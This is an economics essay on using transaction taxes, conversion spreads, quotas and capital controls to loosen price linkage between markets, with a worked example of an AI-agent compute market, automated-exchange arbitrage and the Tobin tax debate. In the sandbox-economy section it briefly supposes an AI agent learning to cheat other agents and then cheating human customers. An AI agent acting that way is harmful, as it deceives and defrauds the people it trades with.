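# Transaction taxes and conversion costs as deliberate limits on arbitrage between markets

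## Arbitrage, price linkage and markets for AI agents

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close substitute, where it is more expensive. It is the main reason a share or a barrel of oil costs roughly the same everywhere it trades. Governments have sometimes tried to weaken it. They have taxed currency conversion and share trading, required foreign investors to keep part of their money in an account that pays no interest, and set a worse exchange rate for money leaving the country than for money entering it. These measures make it more expensive to move value between two markets, so prices there can differ more even though everyone remains free to trade. More recently, researchers have asked how closely to connect the ordinary economy with markets in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, trade with one another.

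AI models run on specialised chips, and firms that own too few of them rent more by the hour from cloud providers. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals put the price of an hour on Nvidia's widely used H100 chip at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Suppose AI agents also have their own market, where they sell each other computing time, among other things, for credits worth one dollar apiece. If a burst of activity pushes the price there to 3.00 credits an hour, a trader can rent an hour from a cloud provider for $2.74, sell it to an agent for 3.00 credits, change the credits into dollars and keep 26 cents.

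Other traders will notice and make the same trade. Their buying raises the cloud price and their selling lowers the agents' price until the two meet and the trade is no longer profitable. Where they meet depends on the size of each market. If the cloud market is much larger, its price barely moves, and the agents' price falls nearly all the way back to 2.74. Price linkage is the degree to which a price change in one market shows up in the other, and here it is nearly complete.

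If every conversion between credits and dollars costs 2%, the trader's 3.00 credits bring in $2.94 and the profit shrinks to 20 cents. The trade still goes ahead, but it stops sooner, when the agents' price has fallen to about 2.80 credits. At that price an hour brings in $2.74 after the charge, which is what the hour cost, so traders have no reason to push the price lower. In the other direction, a trader who buys hours from agents to resell for dollars must first pay 2% to get credits, and so profits only if the agents' price is below about 2.69. Between 2.69 and 2.80 credits, a range economists call the no-arbitrage band, the agents' price can move without arbitrage correcting it.

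The 2% is a wedge, which is any cost of moving value between two markets, such as a tax, a fee, a spread or lost interest. The trader pays it once per deal, because each deal moves computing time one way and money the other. Someone who only wants to hold credits for a while pays it twice, once when buying them and again when selling. A hundred dollars buys 98 credits, which sell for $96.04, so the credits would have to gain about 4.1% against the dollar for their holder to break even.

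All this assumes that traders can see both prices and can resell what they have bought, and computing time does not yet meet either condition very well. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, wrote that H100 rentals had no published price and that two companies could unknowingly pay very different rates for identical capacity. The exchange operator CME Group had planned to change that with futures, contracts that fix a price in advance, on one month's rent of a single chip. The contracts would pay out in cash according to an index, so traders could take a position on the price of computing without renting a chip. CME did not get regulatory approval in time for its October launch (The Information, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*), and in mid-November other exchanges were still seeking approval for their own contracts (Srinivasan,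 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

Resale is at a similar stage. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) describes a plan for companies to resell chip reservations they no longer need, which was still only a proposal in late October. A start-up called Computable already advertises something similar. Its web page *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) offers computing time by the calendar week and promises a standing quote at which the company will buy back unused hours. Such a dealer ordinarily buys at a lower price than it sells at, so a customer who changes plans pays the difference, a conversion cost that no government designed.

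Some apparent price gaps also reflect differences in what is being measured or sold. EconoTimes gave a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same chip in the same week, almost 30% above the $2.74 index. It warned against comparing the two directly because they use different data and time windows, and the index gives more weight to large rentals. An on-demand hour from one provider may be a different product from an hour in a bulk contract. Where prices are this hard to compare, a deliberate charge of 2% would make little difference. It would start to matter as published prices and easy resale made arbitrage cheaper.

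### Sandbox economies and their boundaries

The agents' market in the example is invented, though pieces of it exist. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), a company blog post and so a weak source, describes a service that rents chips by the hour to agents that run continuously. ForkLog (2026) reported that in April 2026 the developers of x402, a payment standard backed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, opened a marketplace of services for agents. Each agent gets a wallet and can buy and sell services, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 launches agentic market to expand AI agent payments*. The x402 standard uses stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. An agent that earns dollar stablecoins already holds something very close to ordinary money, and little separates its market from everyone else's.

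*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind, defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. The sandbox's permeability is the extent to which events inside and outside it affect each other. Price linkage is one part of permeability, and probably the easiest to measure, but influence can cross the boundary in other ways. For example, an agent that learns to cheat other agents may go on to cheat a human customer, and a charge on currency conversion will do little to prevent that.

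Tomašev and colleagues do not think a perfect seal is likely or desirable. A fully impermeable sandbox, they write, "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary currencies. Somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity behind computing time, for example, and an agent currency that could never buy them would be worth little. A fully permeable sandbox that nobody planned amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy. They expect something close to this by default, with a large and highly permeable agent economy emerging by accident, and they suggest a separate agent currency as one source of partial insulation.

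Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a controllable design variable, but they also write that no single actor controls it. The two claims are compatible, though the second makes the first much less reassuring. If one exchange charges 2% to convert credits into dollars and a rival charges nothing, traders will use the rival, and prices inside and outside the sandbox will stay as closely linked as before. The charge loosens the link only if every gateway levies it, or if something closes the gateways that don't. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which people's choices together determine permeability but none of them can set it alone. They add that insulation also depends on how much of all economic activity comes to pass through the sandbox, so the same boundary would have a different effect around a small experiment than around a market that handles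 a tenth of all trade.

### Reasons to loosen the link, and the price of doing so

A looser link between two markets can help keep a crash in one from spreading to the other. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that many researchers attribute to automated trading programs. They warn that a similar event among AI agents could spill into the real economy if the sandbox were permeable enough. There is an older, similar worry about international investors. Neely (1999), in *An Introduction to Capital Controls*, compares them to diners who pick a restaurant because it is crowded. People who know little about an asset watch what others pay for it, so a fall in its price can set off more selling. If a government discourages foreign money from coming in, less can leave when investors start selling. A small percentage charge offers only modest protection,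 however, because a trader who expects a 20% loss by tomorrow will pay 2% to leave today.

A second reason to limit arbitrage is to allow different policies on each side. Neely sets out the standard result that no government can have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own monetary policy all at once. If a central bank cuts interest rates below those abroad while keeping its exchange rate fixed, investors sell domestic assets and move their money out. The bank must then raise rates again or let the currency fall, unless it can slow the outflow. Measures that slow it are usually called capital controls, which Neely defines as policies designed to limit or redirect trade in assets across a border. Some controls restrict quantities through quotas or bans, and others work through prices, with a wedge such as a tax. Malaysia tried both. In September 1998 it fixed its exchange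 rate and barred foreign investors from taking their money home for a year, hoping to lower interest rates without a run on the currency. In February 1999 it replaced the ban with taxes on money going out.

The operator of an agent market could face the same problem. If it promises a dollar for every credit, lets anyone convert freely, and issues extra credits to steer agents towards a project, the recipients can exchange the credits for dollars and spend the money on something else.

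The case against loosening the link is that arbitrage helps meet local demand. When the agents' price rises from 2.74 to 3.00, arbitrage brings in outside chips, and cloud providers learn from the rise that agents want more of them. Under the 2% charge, agents may pay up to 6 cents more per hour than cloud customers do, and cloud providers get no signal from a rise that stays inside that band. Neely gives examples of how free capital movement similarly helps whole countries. Italians borrowed abroad to repair the damage after the earthquake of November 1980, and South Koreans borrowed the equivalent of about 4.3% of national output a year between 1960 and 1980 to finance investment. An open link spreads a local shock over a much bigger market, so a market that closes the link to keep out crises from elsewhere has to absorb more of its own shocks.

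A charge on trading also reduces liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price against themselves, because it drives off some of the traders who would have taken the other side. Matheson (2011), in *Taxing Financial Transactions*, a review of the evidence for the International Monetary Fund, found that such taxes had predictable effects on trading volume and on the value of the taxed assets. Their effect on price volatility, which many supporters hope to reduce, was poorly understood. Neely allows that a control can improve matters when it offsets another market fault that nobody can fix directly, such as reckless borrowing by banks that expect a rescue. But he finds that, historically, governments have mostly used controls to put off hard decisions about monetary and fiscal policy.

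### Four kinds of wedge

Deliberate wedges come in four main forms. They differ in what sets off the payment and in who ends up with the money.

| Wedge | What triggers payment | Who collects | Does the cost depend on how long the money stays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on conversion (a Tobin tax, after the economist James Tobin) | Each exchange of one currency for another | The state that levies it; for a worldwide tax, nobody has settled the question | No: the same charge on the way in and on the way out |
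| Tax on trades (a securities transaction tax) | Each purchase or sale of shares, bonds or derivatives | The state, often through brokers or exchanges | No: it depends on how often the holder trades |
| Compulsory deposit (an unremunerated reserve requirement) | The arrival of capital from abroad | The central bank, which returns the deposit but pays no interest on it | Not if the rule fixes the holding period; the cost then depends on that period and on interest rates |
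| Conversion spread | Entering a currency or credit at one rate and leaving at a worse one | Whoever quotes the rates, such as a dealer, a central bank or a platform | No, unless the rates change during the stay |

None of the four increases with the time money stays, so they weigh most on short-term investment. If a rule makes investors leave 20% of what they bring in with the central bank for a year, when they could earn 5% elsewhere, the lost interest is 1% of the whole sum. That is equivalent to a charge of 4% a year for an investor who stays three months and 0.1% a year for one who stays ten years. The deposit also keeps part of the money from leaving before the year is up, so Gallagher (2012) classes it as a price control on inflows that can act as a quantity control on outflows. An ordinary tax can depend on time too. In Matheson's list of rates for 2010, Brazil charges 0.38% on foreign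 exchange in general and 5.28% on transactions of under 90 days.

Unlike the other measures, the tax on trades does not apply at the boundary between markets. A tax on every sale of computing time inside the agents' market would fall on two agents dealing only with each other, and would miss an outsider who bought credits and held them. It would still weaken arbitrage, since a trader who brings in cloud hours has to sell them, but only as a side effect of taxing all sales. Governments have nonetheless used such taxes widely. Matheson found that members of the G20 group of large economies that taxed share trades mostly charged between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the 2% in the example is high. The trend over the previous two decades had been downwards, as governments tried to make capital cheaper for firms and to keep their financial markets competitive with those abroad.

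## How a percentage cost changes the link between two prices

The chip-rental example is one case of a general rule. Let H be the price of something outside a market and S its price inside. Bringing a unit in costs a trader a fraction t_in of the outside price, on top of the price itself. Taking a unit out costs a fraction t_out of what it sells for outside. A trader who buys outside therefore spends H(1 + t_in) per unit and profits only if S is higher than that. A trader who buys inside and sells outside keeps H(1 − t_out) and profits only if S is lower than that. Neither trade pays as long as

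H(1 − t_out) ≤ S ≤ H(1 + t_in)

which is the no-arbitrage band in general form. For the chip example it puts the upper edge at 2.79 credits and not 2.80, because it adds the 2% to the purchase price instead of taking it out of the trader's receipts.

Suppose H and S both start at 100, with a 2% charge each way. If H falls to 99, the band runs from 97.02 to 100.98, so S can stay at 100. Pass-through, the share of a price shock that reaches the other market, can therefore be zero. If H falls to 95, a trader can buy outside for 95, pay a charge of 1.90 and sell inside for 100. Traders repeat this until S is 96.9 or less, so S loses at least 3.1 of the 5 points, a pass-through of at least 62%. If H falls to 70, S must fall to 71.4 or less, which is at least 28.6 points out of 30, or 95%.

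The charge holds back roughly the same small amount, 1.9 points in the second case and 1.4 in the third, so it blocks a smaller share of a larger shock. If the outside price falls from 100 to H, the minimum pass-through is 1 − t_in × H / (100 − H), or zero where this is negative. It stays at zero until H falls to about 98, then rises quickly towards one. A flat percentage charge therefore blocks small shocks and lets large ones through almost whole. These are minimums because people inside the market who see the outside price collapse may sell without waiting for any arbitrageur, and a charge on crossing the boundary doesn't stop them.

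How much of a shock passes through depends on where S starts in the band as well as on the size of the shock. After H has fallen to 95, S sits at 96.9, the top edge of the band. If H then falls one more point to 94, the edge moves down to 95.88 and S has to fall with it, so the shock passes through one for one. If H recovers instead, arbitrage doesn't push S up until H reaches about 98.9. If the outside price drifts down for months, the local price will spend most of that time at the top edge, about 2% higher than it would otherwise be and just as exposed to each new fall. Over longer periods the two prices still move together, because the cost only allows a gap of about 2% between them, so if H doubles, S must roughly double too.

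The Swedish economist Eli Heckscher set out the idea in a 1916 essay, reprinted in Swedish in Henriksson and Lundahl's *Janusansiktet Eli Heckscher*. Under the gold standard, a bill payable in Berlin was a claim on a fixed quantity of gold there, so its price in Stockholm could fall below par only by the cost of shipping the gold. When gold was no longer available, Heckscher argued, ordinary goods took its place, and the bill could fall until it was profitable to use it to buy German goods and ship them to Sweden. He called this limit a commodity point. Because goods cost more to ship than gold, the commodity points lay further apart than the old gold points, and between them supply and demand for bills set the exchange rate. Heckscher was objecting to his colleague Gustav Cassel, who had written that the ratio of two countries' price levels determines their exchange rate. On Heckscher's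 account, that ratio gives only the middle of a band, and a currency can weaken abroad without losing any purchasing power at home.

### Flat fees, rising fees and quotas

A flat percentage is only one way to charge for a crossing. To compare it with others, we assume that every thousand units traders bring in lowers the inside price by one point, and that the outside market is so large that these trades don't affect its price. Under the flat 2% charge, traders bring in 3,100 units when H falls to 95 and 28,600 units when it falls to 70.

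A fee can instead rise with net flow, the amount coming in minus the amount going out. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by one point for every thousand units of net inflow. Each shipment then reduces the profit on the next one, because it lowers S and raises the fee. With H at 95, traders stop after 2,500 units, when S is 97.5 and the fee is 2.5 points. Half the shock has then passed through, and this share is the same for a shock of any size. In general, if each unit lowers the inside price by b and raises the fee by k, traders bring in Q units until 100 − bQ = H + kQ. The inside price has then fallen by b/(b + k) of the shock, so an operator can lower the pass-through by raising k.

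A quota caps the quantity traded without adding a cost. If traders may bring in at most 3,000 units, arbitrage works perfectly until they reach the cap and then stops.

| Outside price falls from 100 to | Flat 2% fee: inside price (pass-through) | Fee rising with net flow | Quota of 3,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 (0%) | 99.5 (50%) | 99 (100%) |
| 95 | 96.9 (62%) | 97.5 (50%) | 97 (60%) |
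| 70 | 71.4 (95%) | 85 (50%) | 97 (10%) |

A flat fee suits an operator who wants to ignore everyday price noise outside, while a quota suits one who wants protection from a crash there. Heckscher described the extreme case of a quota, writing that the commodity point moves away almost without limit for a country that lets no goods out and has no securities to sell. Wartime export licences also pushed the point outwards, by as much as traders would have paid to avoid the trouble of getting them.

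Strong protection also has drawbacks. In the 30-point crash, the rising fee reaches 15 points on something that costs 70, or more than 21%, and a trader who finds an unofficial way round it saves all of that. The quota leaves a gap of 27 points, which goes to whoever holds the permits unless the operator sells them. Both designs also reward people for moving early, because the first to cross pay the lowest fee or get through before the quota runs out. That could encourage the rush they are meant to prevent.

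The effect of a quota or a rising fee also depends on how long the operator counts inflows before starting again from zero. If the quota is 3,000 units a day, the gap left on Monday evening attracts another 3,000 units on Tuesday, and a 30-point gap closes in ten days. If the rising fee goes back to zero every morning, the gap halves each day. Daily limits like these delay the shock without reducing it, though the delay may be worth having if the crash outside is brief. To hold S at 85 for as long as H stays at 70, the operator has to keep counting past inflows. A market that steadily buys more from outside than it sells would then face an ever higher fee on ordinary purchases. The flat fee needs no counting, and its small gap can last indefinitely.

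### Blurred edges, and how to find them in price data

The formula assumes that all traders face the same cost, have enough money and can complete both halves of the deal at once. Real traders differ, and if their own costs range from 0.5% to 3% on top of the 2% charge, arbitrage begins at a gap of 2.5% and reaches full strength only at 5%.

Arbitrageurs also have limited capital, and the last part of an arbitrage trade earns very little. If the price moves linearly with the quantity traded, half of the most profitable trade earns three quarters of the maximum profit. *Pools as Portfolios* (2026) reports that arbitrageurs stop early on automated exchanges, which are programs that hold a reserve of two or more assets and set prices by a formula. Their trades were 54–71% of the most profitable size and captured 81–99% of the available profit. Completing the trades would have tied up more money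 for little extra profit, but stopping early left the price somewhat outside the band.

A shipment takes weeks, and the price gap that justified it may close before it arrives. Some traders must also spend money before they can start, for example on a distribution network abroad, and will not do so for a gap that may not last. Obstfeld and Taylor, in *Nonlinear Aspects of Goods-Market Arbitrage and Adjustment* (1997), point out that this uncertainty makes the band wider than freight and tariffs alone would imply.

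In *Dynamic Equilibrium and the Real Exchange Rate in a Spatially Separated World* (1992), Bernard Dumas modelled two countries separated by an "ocean", where moving capital across costs a fixed proportion of its value. Gaps between the two prices persist, and the force that pulls them together is not proportional to the gap. On average the price drifts back towards parity, yet at any given moment it is more likely to move away. This is possible if the moves back are less frequent but larger. In an earlier version, *Pricing Physical Assets Internationally* (1988), he stressed that these gaps are compatible with efficient financial markets, so a price difference between two places does not prove that traders have missed something.

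The usual way of measuring price linkage can therefore mislead. Economists commonly assume that a gap closes by the same fraction every month, whatever its size. If there is a band within which arbitrage is unprofitable, this method averages months when arbitrage was narrowing the gap with months when it was not. Obstfeld and Taylor used artificial data to show how large the error can be. They generated 2,000 periods in which 10% of any excess over the band's edge disappeared each period, while gaps inside the band moved at random. The usual method gave a speed of about 5% per period, and 500 repetitions gave nearly the same result.

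Their alternative, a threshold model, estimates the width of the band and the speed of adjustment together. If x is the gap and c is the distance from parity to each edge of the band, next month's change is random when x lies between −c and c. When x is above c, a fixed fraction of the excess, x − c, tends to disappear each month. When x is below −c, it tends to rise toward −c in the same way. The price returns to the edge of the band rather than to parity, as expected from arbitrage. To find c, Obstfeld and Taylor tried values in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. For each value, they sorted the months into those inside and those outside the band and calculated how well the model fit, then kept the value with the best fit.

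They applied the method to monthly consumer prices from 1980 to 1995 in 32 cities and countries, measured against the United States. Across all the places, c averaged between 7.1% and 9.8%, depending on the type of goods. For the general price index, it was about 0.5% between American cities and 8.9% for Europe. Gaps outside the band had a half-life of about 8 months, compared with 18 months by the usual method. The band tended to be wider for more distant places and those with more volatile exchange rates.

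The estimates are plausible but not firm. In most cases Obstfeld and Taylor could not reject the simpler model without a band, perhaps because 15 years is a short time to observe such slow movements. They used price indices for whole baskets, which include costs that cannot be shipped, such as shop rents and wages. They also removed long-run trends first, so c measures how far the price gap can move from its trend and cannot show a permanent difference in price. Someone estimating the band around a market for AI agents would have better data if both sides sold the same thing and recorded every trade.

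### Arbitrage against an automated exchange

Automated exchanges come close to that, and they charge a percentage fee on each trade. Their quoted price changes only when somebody trades with them, so when the price elsewhere moves, the quote is out of date until an arbitrageur corrects it, at the expense of the people who own the reserve. On a blockchain, these corrections must also wait for the next block, the batch in which the network processes trades.

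Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, calculated how often such a correction is profitable. In their model the outside price wanders at random in small steps, and an arbitrageur compares the two prices whenever a block arrives. If the gap is larger than the fee, the arbitrageur trades until it equals the fee, which leaves the price at the edge of the band. Otherwise nothing happens. In the long run, the share of blocks that offer a profitable trade is

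1 / (1 + γ / (σ√(Δt/2)))

where γ is the fee, σ is the volatility of the outside price per day and Δt is the average time between blocks, in days. The lower part of the fraction compares the fee with the distance the price typically moves in half the time between blocks.

With a volatility of 5% a day, a fee of 0.3% and a block every 12 seconds, the typical move is 5% divided by 120, or about 0.042%, because half of 12 seconds is 1/14,400 of a day and the square root of that is 1/120. The fee is 7.2 times as large as this move, so the share is 1/(1 + 7.2), or about 12%. With a 2% fee, the ratio rises to 48 and the share falls to 1/49, or about 2%. Higher volatility or a longer wait between blocks raises the share. With the 0.3% fee and two minutes between blocks, it is about 30%.

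A share of 2% measures how often arbitrageurs act. When the gap exceeds the fee, they close the excess at the next block, so the figure does not mean that only 2% of price changes get through. The standard deviation of the gap in the same model is a better measure of how loose the link is. With no fee it is still about 0.06%, because traders have to wait for blocks. It is about 0.2% with the 0.3% fee and 1.2% with the 2% fee. Within the band every gap is equally likely, so the price has no tendency to stay near parity.

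The fee also affects how arbitrage gains are divided between arbitrageurs and the owners of the reserve. Without a fee, arbitrageurs take a steady amount from the owners by trading against outdated quotes. Milionis and colleagues found that when fees are low and blocks are frequent, a fee splits roughly this amount between them in the proportions given by the formula. In the 12% example, arbitrageurs keep about 12% and the owners get back the rest as fees.

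The model's weak point is its assumption that prices move only in small steps. In *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026) compared the model with trades from September 2025 in one of the largest reserves on Uniswap, an automated exchange on the Ethereum blockchain. The model predicted 161 arbitrage trades a day, while a filter for detecting such trades found about 737. Allowing for sudden jumps raised the prediction to 507. However, the version with jumps predicted $3.7 million of arbitrage a day, while the filter counted $2.0 million. Ladóczki and colleagues think the filter misses some arbitrageurs, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, jumps evidently matter. In December 2024 the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, went from 3,542 to 3,640 dollars in a single second. A jump of that size, 2.8%, takes the price past a 2% band at once, even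 if ordinary movements rarely reach the edge.

In July 2025 Base, a blockchain that Coinbase operates, cut the time between blocks from two seconds to a fifth of a second. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (Jia and Yu, 2026) compares one exchange on Base with its counterpart on a blockchain that had made no such change. After the cut, prices on Base followed outside prices more closely, and the gross profit from arbitrage fell by about 29%. With the exchange's fee of 0.05% and volatility of 5% a day, the formula predicts a fall of about 62%. Price jumps may account for some of the difference, since a large jump is profitable for arbitrageurs at any block speed. The exchange did not become better for its ordinary users, because the reserve available for trading at the current price shrank by about 19% and the cost of moving the price with a trade of about one ether rose by 47%.

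The latest version of Uniswap also allows a reserve's fee to change with every block or even every trade. Ghasemlu (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers*, calculated which fee would earn the owners most. This fee rises when the outside price becomes more volatile, because outdated quotes then lose more money, and the band widens with it. If volatility never changed, a constant fee would be best, and in simulations the variable fee gave only a modest gain over the best constant one. For an operator who wants insulation, a variable fee has the advantage that it is highest in turbulent periods, when a flat 2% protects least. But it may rise too late for a sudden crash, since volatility increases only once the price has moved.

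Such a fee also falls on everyone who trades. *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2025) notes that an automated exchange cannot set its fee according to the current price elsewhere or the trader's motive. Raising the fee to slow arbitrage therefore also raises it for someone who trades only to pay for a service.

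## Tobin's tax on currency conversion

The Yale economist James Tobin ran into the same difficulty when he proposed a tax on every currency exchange. He wanted to slow the movement of financial capital between countries, but the tax would also fall on importers paying foreign suppliers, and he saw no way to separate the two kinds of transaction. He first proposed the tax in lectures at Princeton in 1972. When it attracted no interest, he tried again in a 1978 address to the Eastern Economic Association, which a journal later reprinted as Tobin (2003), *A Proposal for Monetary Reform*.

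Under the Bretton Woods system, which broke down in the early 1970s, governments fixed the value of their currencies against the dollar. Many economists hoped that floating exchange rates, which markets set, would free each country to run its own monetary policy. Tobin still preferred floating rates in 1978, but he thought the debate over the two systems missed the main problem, which was that private money moved between currencies too easily under either one.

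Tobin argued that goods and workers respond slowly to price differences between countries, while money can cross a border at once and exchange rates jump within moments. When investors move large sums, an economy loses jobs or output because its firms and workers cannot adapt in time.

Fast-moving money also leaves little room for national interest rates to differ. Even under floating rates, when a central bank cuts its rate to fight a recession, investors leave, the currency falls, and much of the stimulus has to come through exports. Tobin thought this a poor substitute for ordinary monetary policy. Import prices rise quickly while the trade balance may take a long time to improve, and one country gains exports at another's expense. He also did not trust traders to find the right exchange rate. Nobody in 1978 had a good basis for estimating what the dollar should be worth in German marks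 in 1980 or 1985, so traders mostly guessed what other traders would think.

One remedy is a common currency. West Virginia has no currency of its own to defend, and when its industries decline, its workers can move to other states. Tobin thought a common currency between countries was out of reach in the twentieth century, though eleven European countries launched the euro in 1999. He instead proposed a modest separation of national money markets, to "throw some sand in the wheels".

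Tobin's main aim for the tax was to give countries more room to set their own monetary policy, though he also wanted to moderate swings in major exchange rates. Eichengreen, Tobin and Wyplosz (1994), in *Two Cases for Sand in the Wheels of International Finance*, wrote that the principal purpose was to give national monetary policies more autonomy, and added: "That does not depend on its success in reducing volatility." Evidence that such a tax failed to calm exchange rates would therefore not refute his main argument for it. Tobin (1996), in *A currency transactions tax, why and how*, again spoke of creating room for domestic interest rates to differ. Later accounts often treat lower volatility as the main aim, as Spahn (1996) does in *The Tobin Tax and Exchange Rate Stability*.

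### The arithmetic of a round trip

Suppose an American investor moves money into a German deposit for y years and then brings it home. The investor pays the tax, t, on each conversion, or about 2t in total, however long the money stays in Germany. If the German deposit pays g more per year than an American one, the investor gains g × y in extra interest. The investment is therefore worthwhile only if the yield gap, g, is larger than 2t / y.

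With a 1% tax, the required gap is 8 percentage points a year for a three-month stay (2% divided by 0.25 years) and 2 points for a one-year stay. Both figures are Tobin's. The table extends them to other periods and to a tax of 0.1%.

| Time abroad | Extra yield needed with a 1% tax (points a year) | Extra yield needed with a 0.1% tax (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 730 | 73 |
| One month | 24 | 2.4 |
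| Three months | 8 | 0.8 |
| One year | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ten years | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The shortcut is slightly too low, because the investor also pays tax on the interest when bringing it home. Frankel (1995), in *How Well Do Foreign Exchange Markets Function*, gives (i + 2t/y) / (1 − t) as the foreign yield needed to match a domestic yield of i. If American deposits pay 5%, a three-month German deposit must pay 13.1%, rather than the 13% given by the shortcut.

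The tax is an even smaller obstacle to permanent investment. Tobin wrote that an investor who leaves the principal abroad and regularly brings home the earnings would need a 2% advantage, meaning 2% of the return rather than two percentage points. After the 1% tax, $100 buys $99 worth of a foreign business, and the investor keeps 99% of each year's profit, so the business has to earn about 5.1% to match 5% at home. Tobin hoped to deter short-term holdings in another currency while leaving factories and long-term holdings almost unaffected.

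The same formula shows how far a central bank could keep its interest rates below foreign rates. With a 1% tax, its three-month rate can be up to 8 points lower before investors profit from moving money abroad for three months. But if they expect the gap to last a year, they can leave their money abroad for the year, and a gap of just over 2 points is enough to attract them. The gap multiplied by its expected duration in years cannot go much above 2%, so the central bank can maintain a large gap briefly or a small one for longer. Tobin expected governments to regain only some of their short-run autonomy and thought they would still have to coordinate their policies.

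The tax rate therefore matters, and Tobin later lowered it. According to Spahn (2002), in *On the Feasibility of a Tax on Foreign Exchange Transactions*, a report for the German government, Tobin came to favour a tax of between 0.1% and 0.25%. A 0.1% tax leaves room for one-year interest rates to differ by 0.2 points, less than the quarter-point step in which central banks usually change their rates.

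There is also a dispute about whether the tax deters short-term trades in particular. Terzi (2003), in *Is a transactions tax an effective means to stabilize the foreign exchange*, argues that expressing the tax as an annual rate exaggerates its effect on speculators, who seek a rise in the currency rather than interest. With a 1% tax, the currency must rise by about 2% before a round trip breaks even, whether the trader holds it for an hour or a year. Terzi concludes that the tax deters trades with small expected gains, however long they last. This is right for traders betting on a sudden fall, but interest does grow with time, so Tobin's arithmetic holds for investors seeking interest, whose flows he most wanted to slow. Terzi acknowledges that the two views often agree in practice, because most short-term trades also aim at small gains.

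### What the tax would have to cover

Tobin wanted all governments to agree on one tax rate and each to collect the tax within its own territory. Britain would tax every conversion made in London, even between dollars and marks. The tax would cover purchases of any financial asset in another currency, from banknotes to shares. Tobin did not want to add even a small barrier to trade, but he included payments for goods and services because traders could otherwise disguise financial transactions as trade. Countries with closely linked economies could form areas within which no tax applied, perhaps with the consent of the International Monetary Fund. The revenue could go to the Fund or to the World Bank.

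Tobin expected people to find ingenious ways around the tax, but he thought these would not defeat its main purpose because they would also cost something. This argument holds only up to a point, since traders will take the cheapest route available. If they can avoid a 1% tax at a cost of 0.05%, the gap that can persist between three-month interest rates falls from 8 percentage points to 0.4.

### Expected devaluations

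Like any flat charge, the tax does little to deter bets on large movements. Kasa (1999), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, points out that betting against a currency can be worthwhile even when a devaluation is fairly unlikely. If the possible devaluation is 10% and the round trip costs 2%, the bet breaks even on average when the probability of devaluation is 20%. With a tax of 0.1% on each conversion, a probability of 2% is enough.

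Davidson (1997) argued that a tax of the usual size would have a negligible effect on short-term speculation, and that stronger measures were often needed. He thought the tax would probably discourage trade in goods, and the arbitrage that keeps prices in line, more than it discouraged speculation. Eichengreen and colleagues, including Tobin, had already conceded part of this. They wrote that the tax could not protect an exchange rate that was plainly wrong, since speculators would gain far more from its inevitable correction than they paid in tax.

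Palley (2001), in *Destabilizing Speculation and the Case for an International Currency Transactions Tax*, replies that the tax is meant to discourage trades that have no basis in economic conditions but can start a self-reinforcing movement, such as buying a currency only because it has been rising. Palley says it was never meant to save badly overvalued currencies. He compares the exchange rate to a boulder on a hill, which is very hard to stop once it is rolling, though a small wedge placed under it beforehand may keep it still.

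This is a reasonable defence of a more limited tax, but it is a large concession, because Palley himself traces the revival of interest in the idea to the crises in Mexico in 1994 and East Asia in 1997. Terzi judged that a 1% tax could not have prevented the large falls in the Mexican peso or the Thai baht.

Whether a small tax would stop an attack on a currency depends on how traders behave. Erturk (2002), in *Why the Tobin Tax Can Be Stabilizing*, answers Davidson with a simple model in which traders push the price towards the level they expect. The price settles down if how strongly a price change shifts their expectations, multiplied by how fast they act, is less than one. Suppose traders respond to a rise of 1% by expecting a further movement of 1.5%. If they act at full speed, with a value of 1, the product is 1.5 and the price keeps moving away from where it was. If the tax slows them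 to 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the price returns to where it was. But Erturk assumes that the tax makes traders wait, and leaves open whether a small one would slow them enough to stop an attack.

Some evidence supports the idea that short-term traders chase prices. Frankel reports surveys from the 1980s in which exchange-rate forecasters, after a currency rose by 1%, expected on average a further rise of 0.13% over the coming week but a fall of 0.33% over the coming year. People trading on the weekly forecasts would add to a movement, while people trading on the yearly ones would dampen it. A tax that drove out mainly the first group could therefore steady the exchange rate. However, the surveys measure forecasts, not trades, and Kasa adds that economists have no reliable model of how exchange rates would behave without speculation.

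### Chains of dealers

Currency dealers trade mostly with one another. A bank that buys yen from an exporter usually doesn't want to keep them, so it sells them to another bank, which may do the same. Frankel compares the yen to a hot potato that dealers pass on until someone is willing to hold it. In the April 1995 surveys he used, only about 18% of trades in London and New York involved a customer outside the financial industry.

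A tax on each of these trades would add up along the chain. Spahn put the share of customers outside banking at 13.3% and calculated that, if dealers passed on the whole tax, its burden on those customers could be as much as 7.5 times the official rate. An importer converting $1 million under a 0.1% tax would pay up to $7,500 instead of $1,000. Dealers' margins in the busiest currency markets, measured as the gap between buying and selling prices, were only about 0.01%, so Spahn wanted the tax rate to be no higher than that, and preferably half as high.

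Frankel suggested that a large tax could also push currency trading onto a central exchange, where customers' orders would be matched directly and the chain would mostly disappear. He estimated that a 1% tax could cut worldwide turnover from $1,230 billion a day to as little as $151 billion, which would remove much of the multiplication. But he couldn't say whether the new system would serve customers better, and he was unwilling to test it by experiment.

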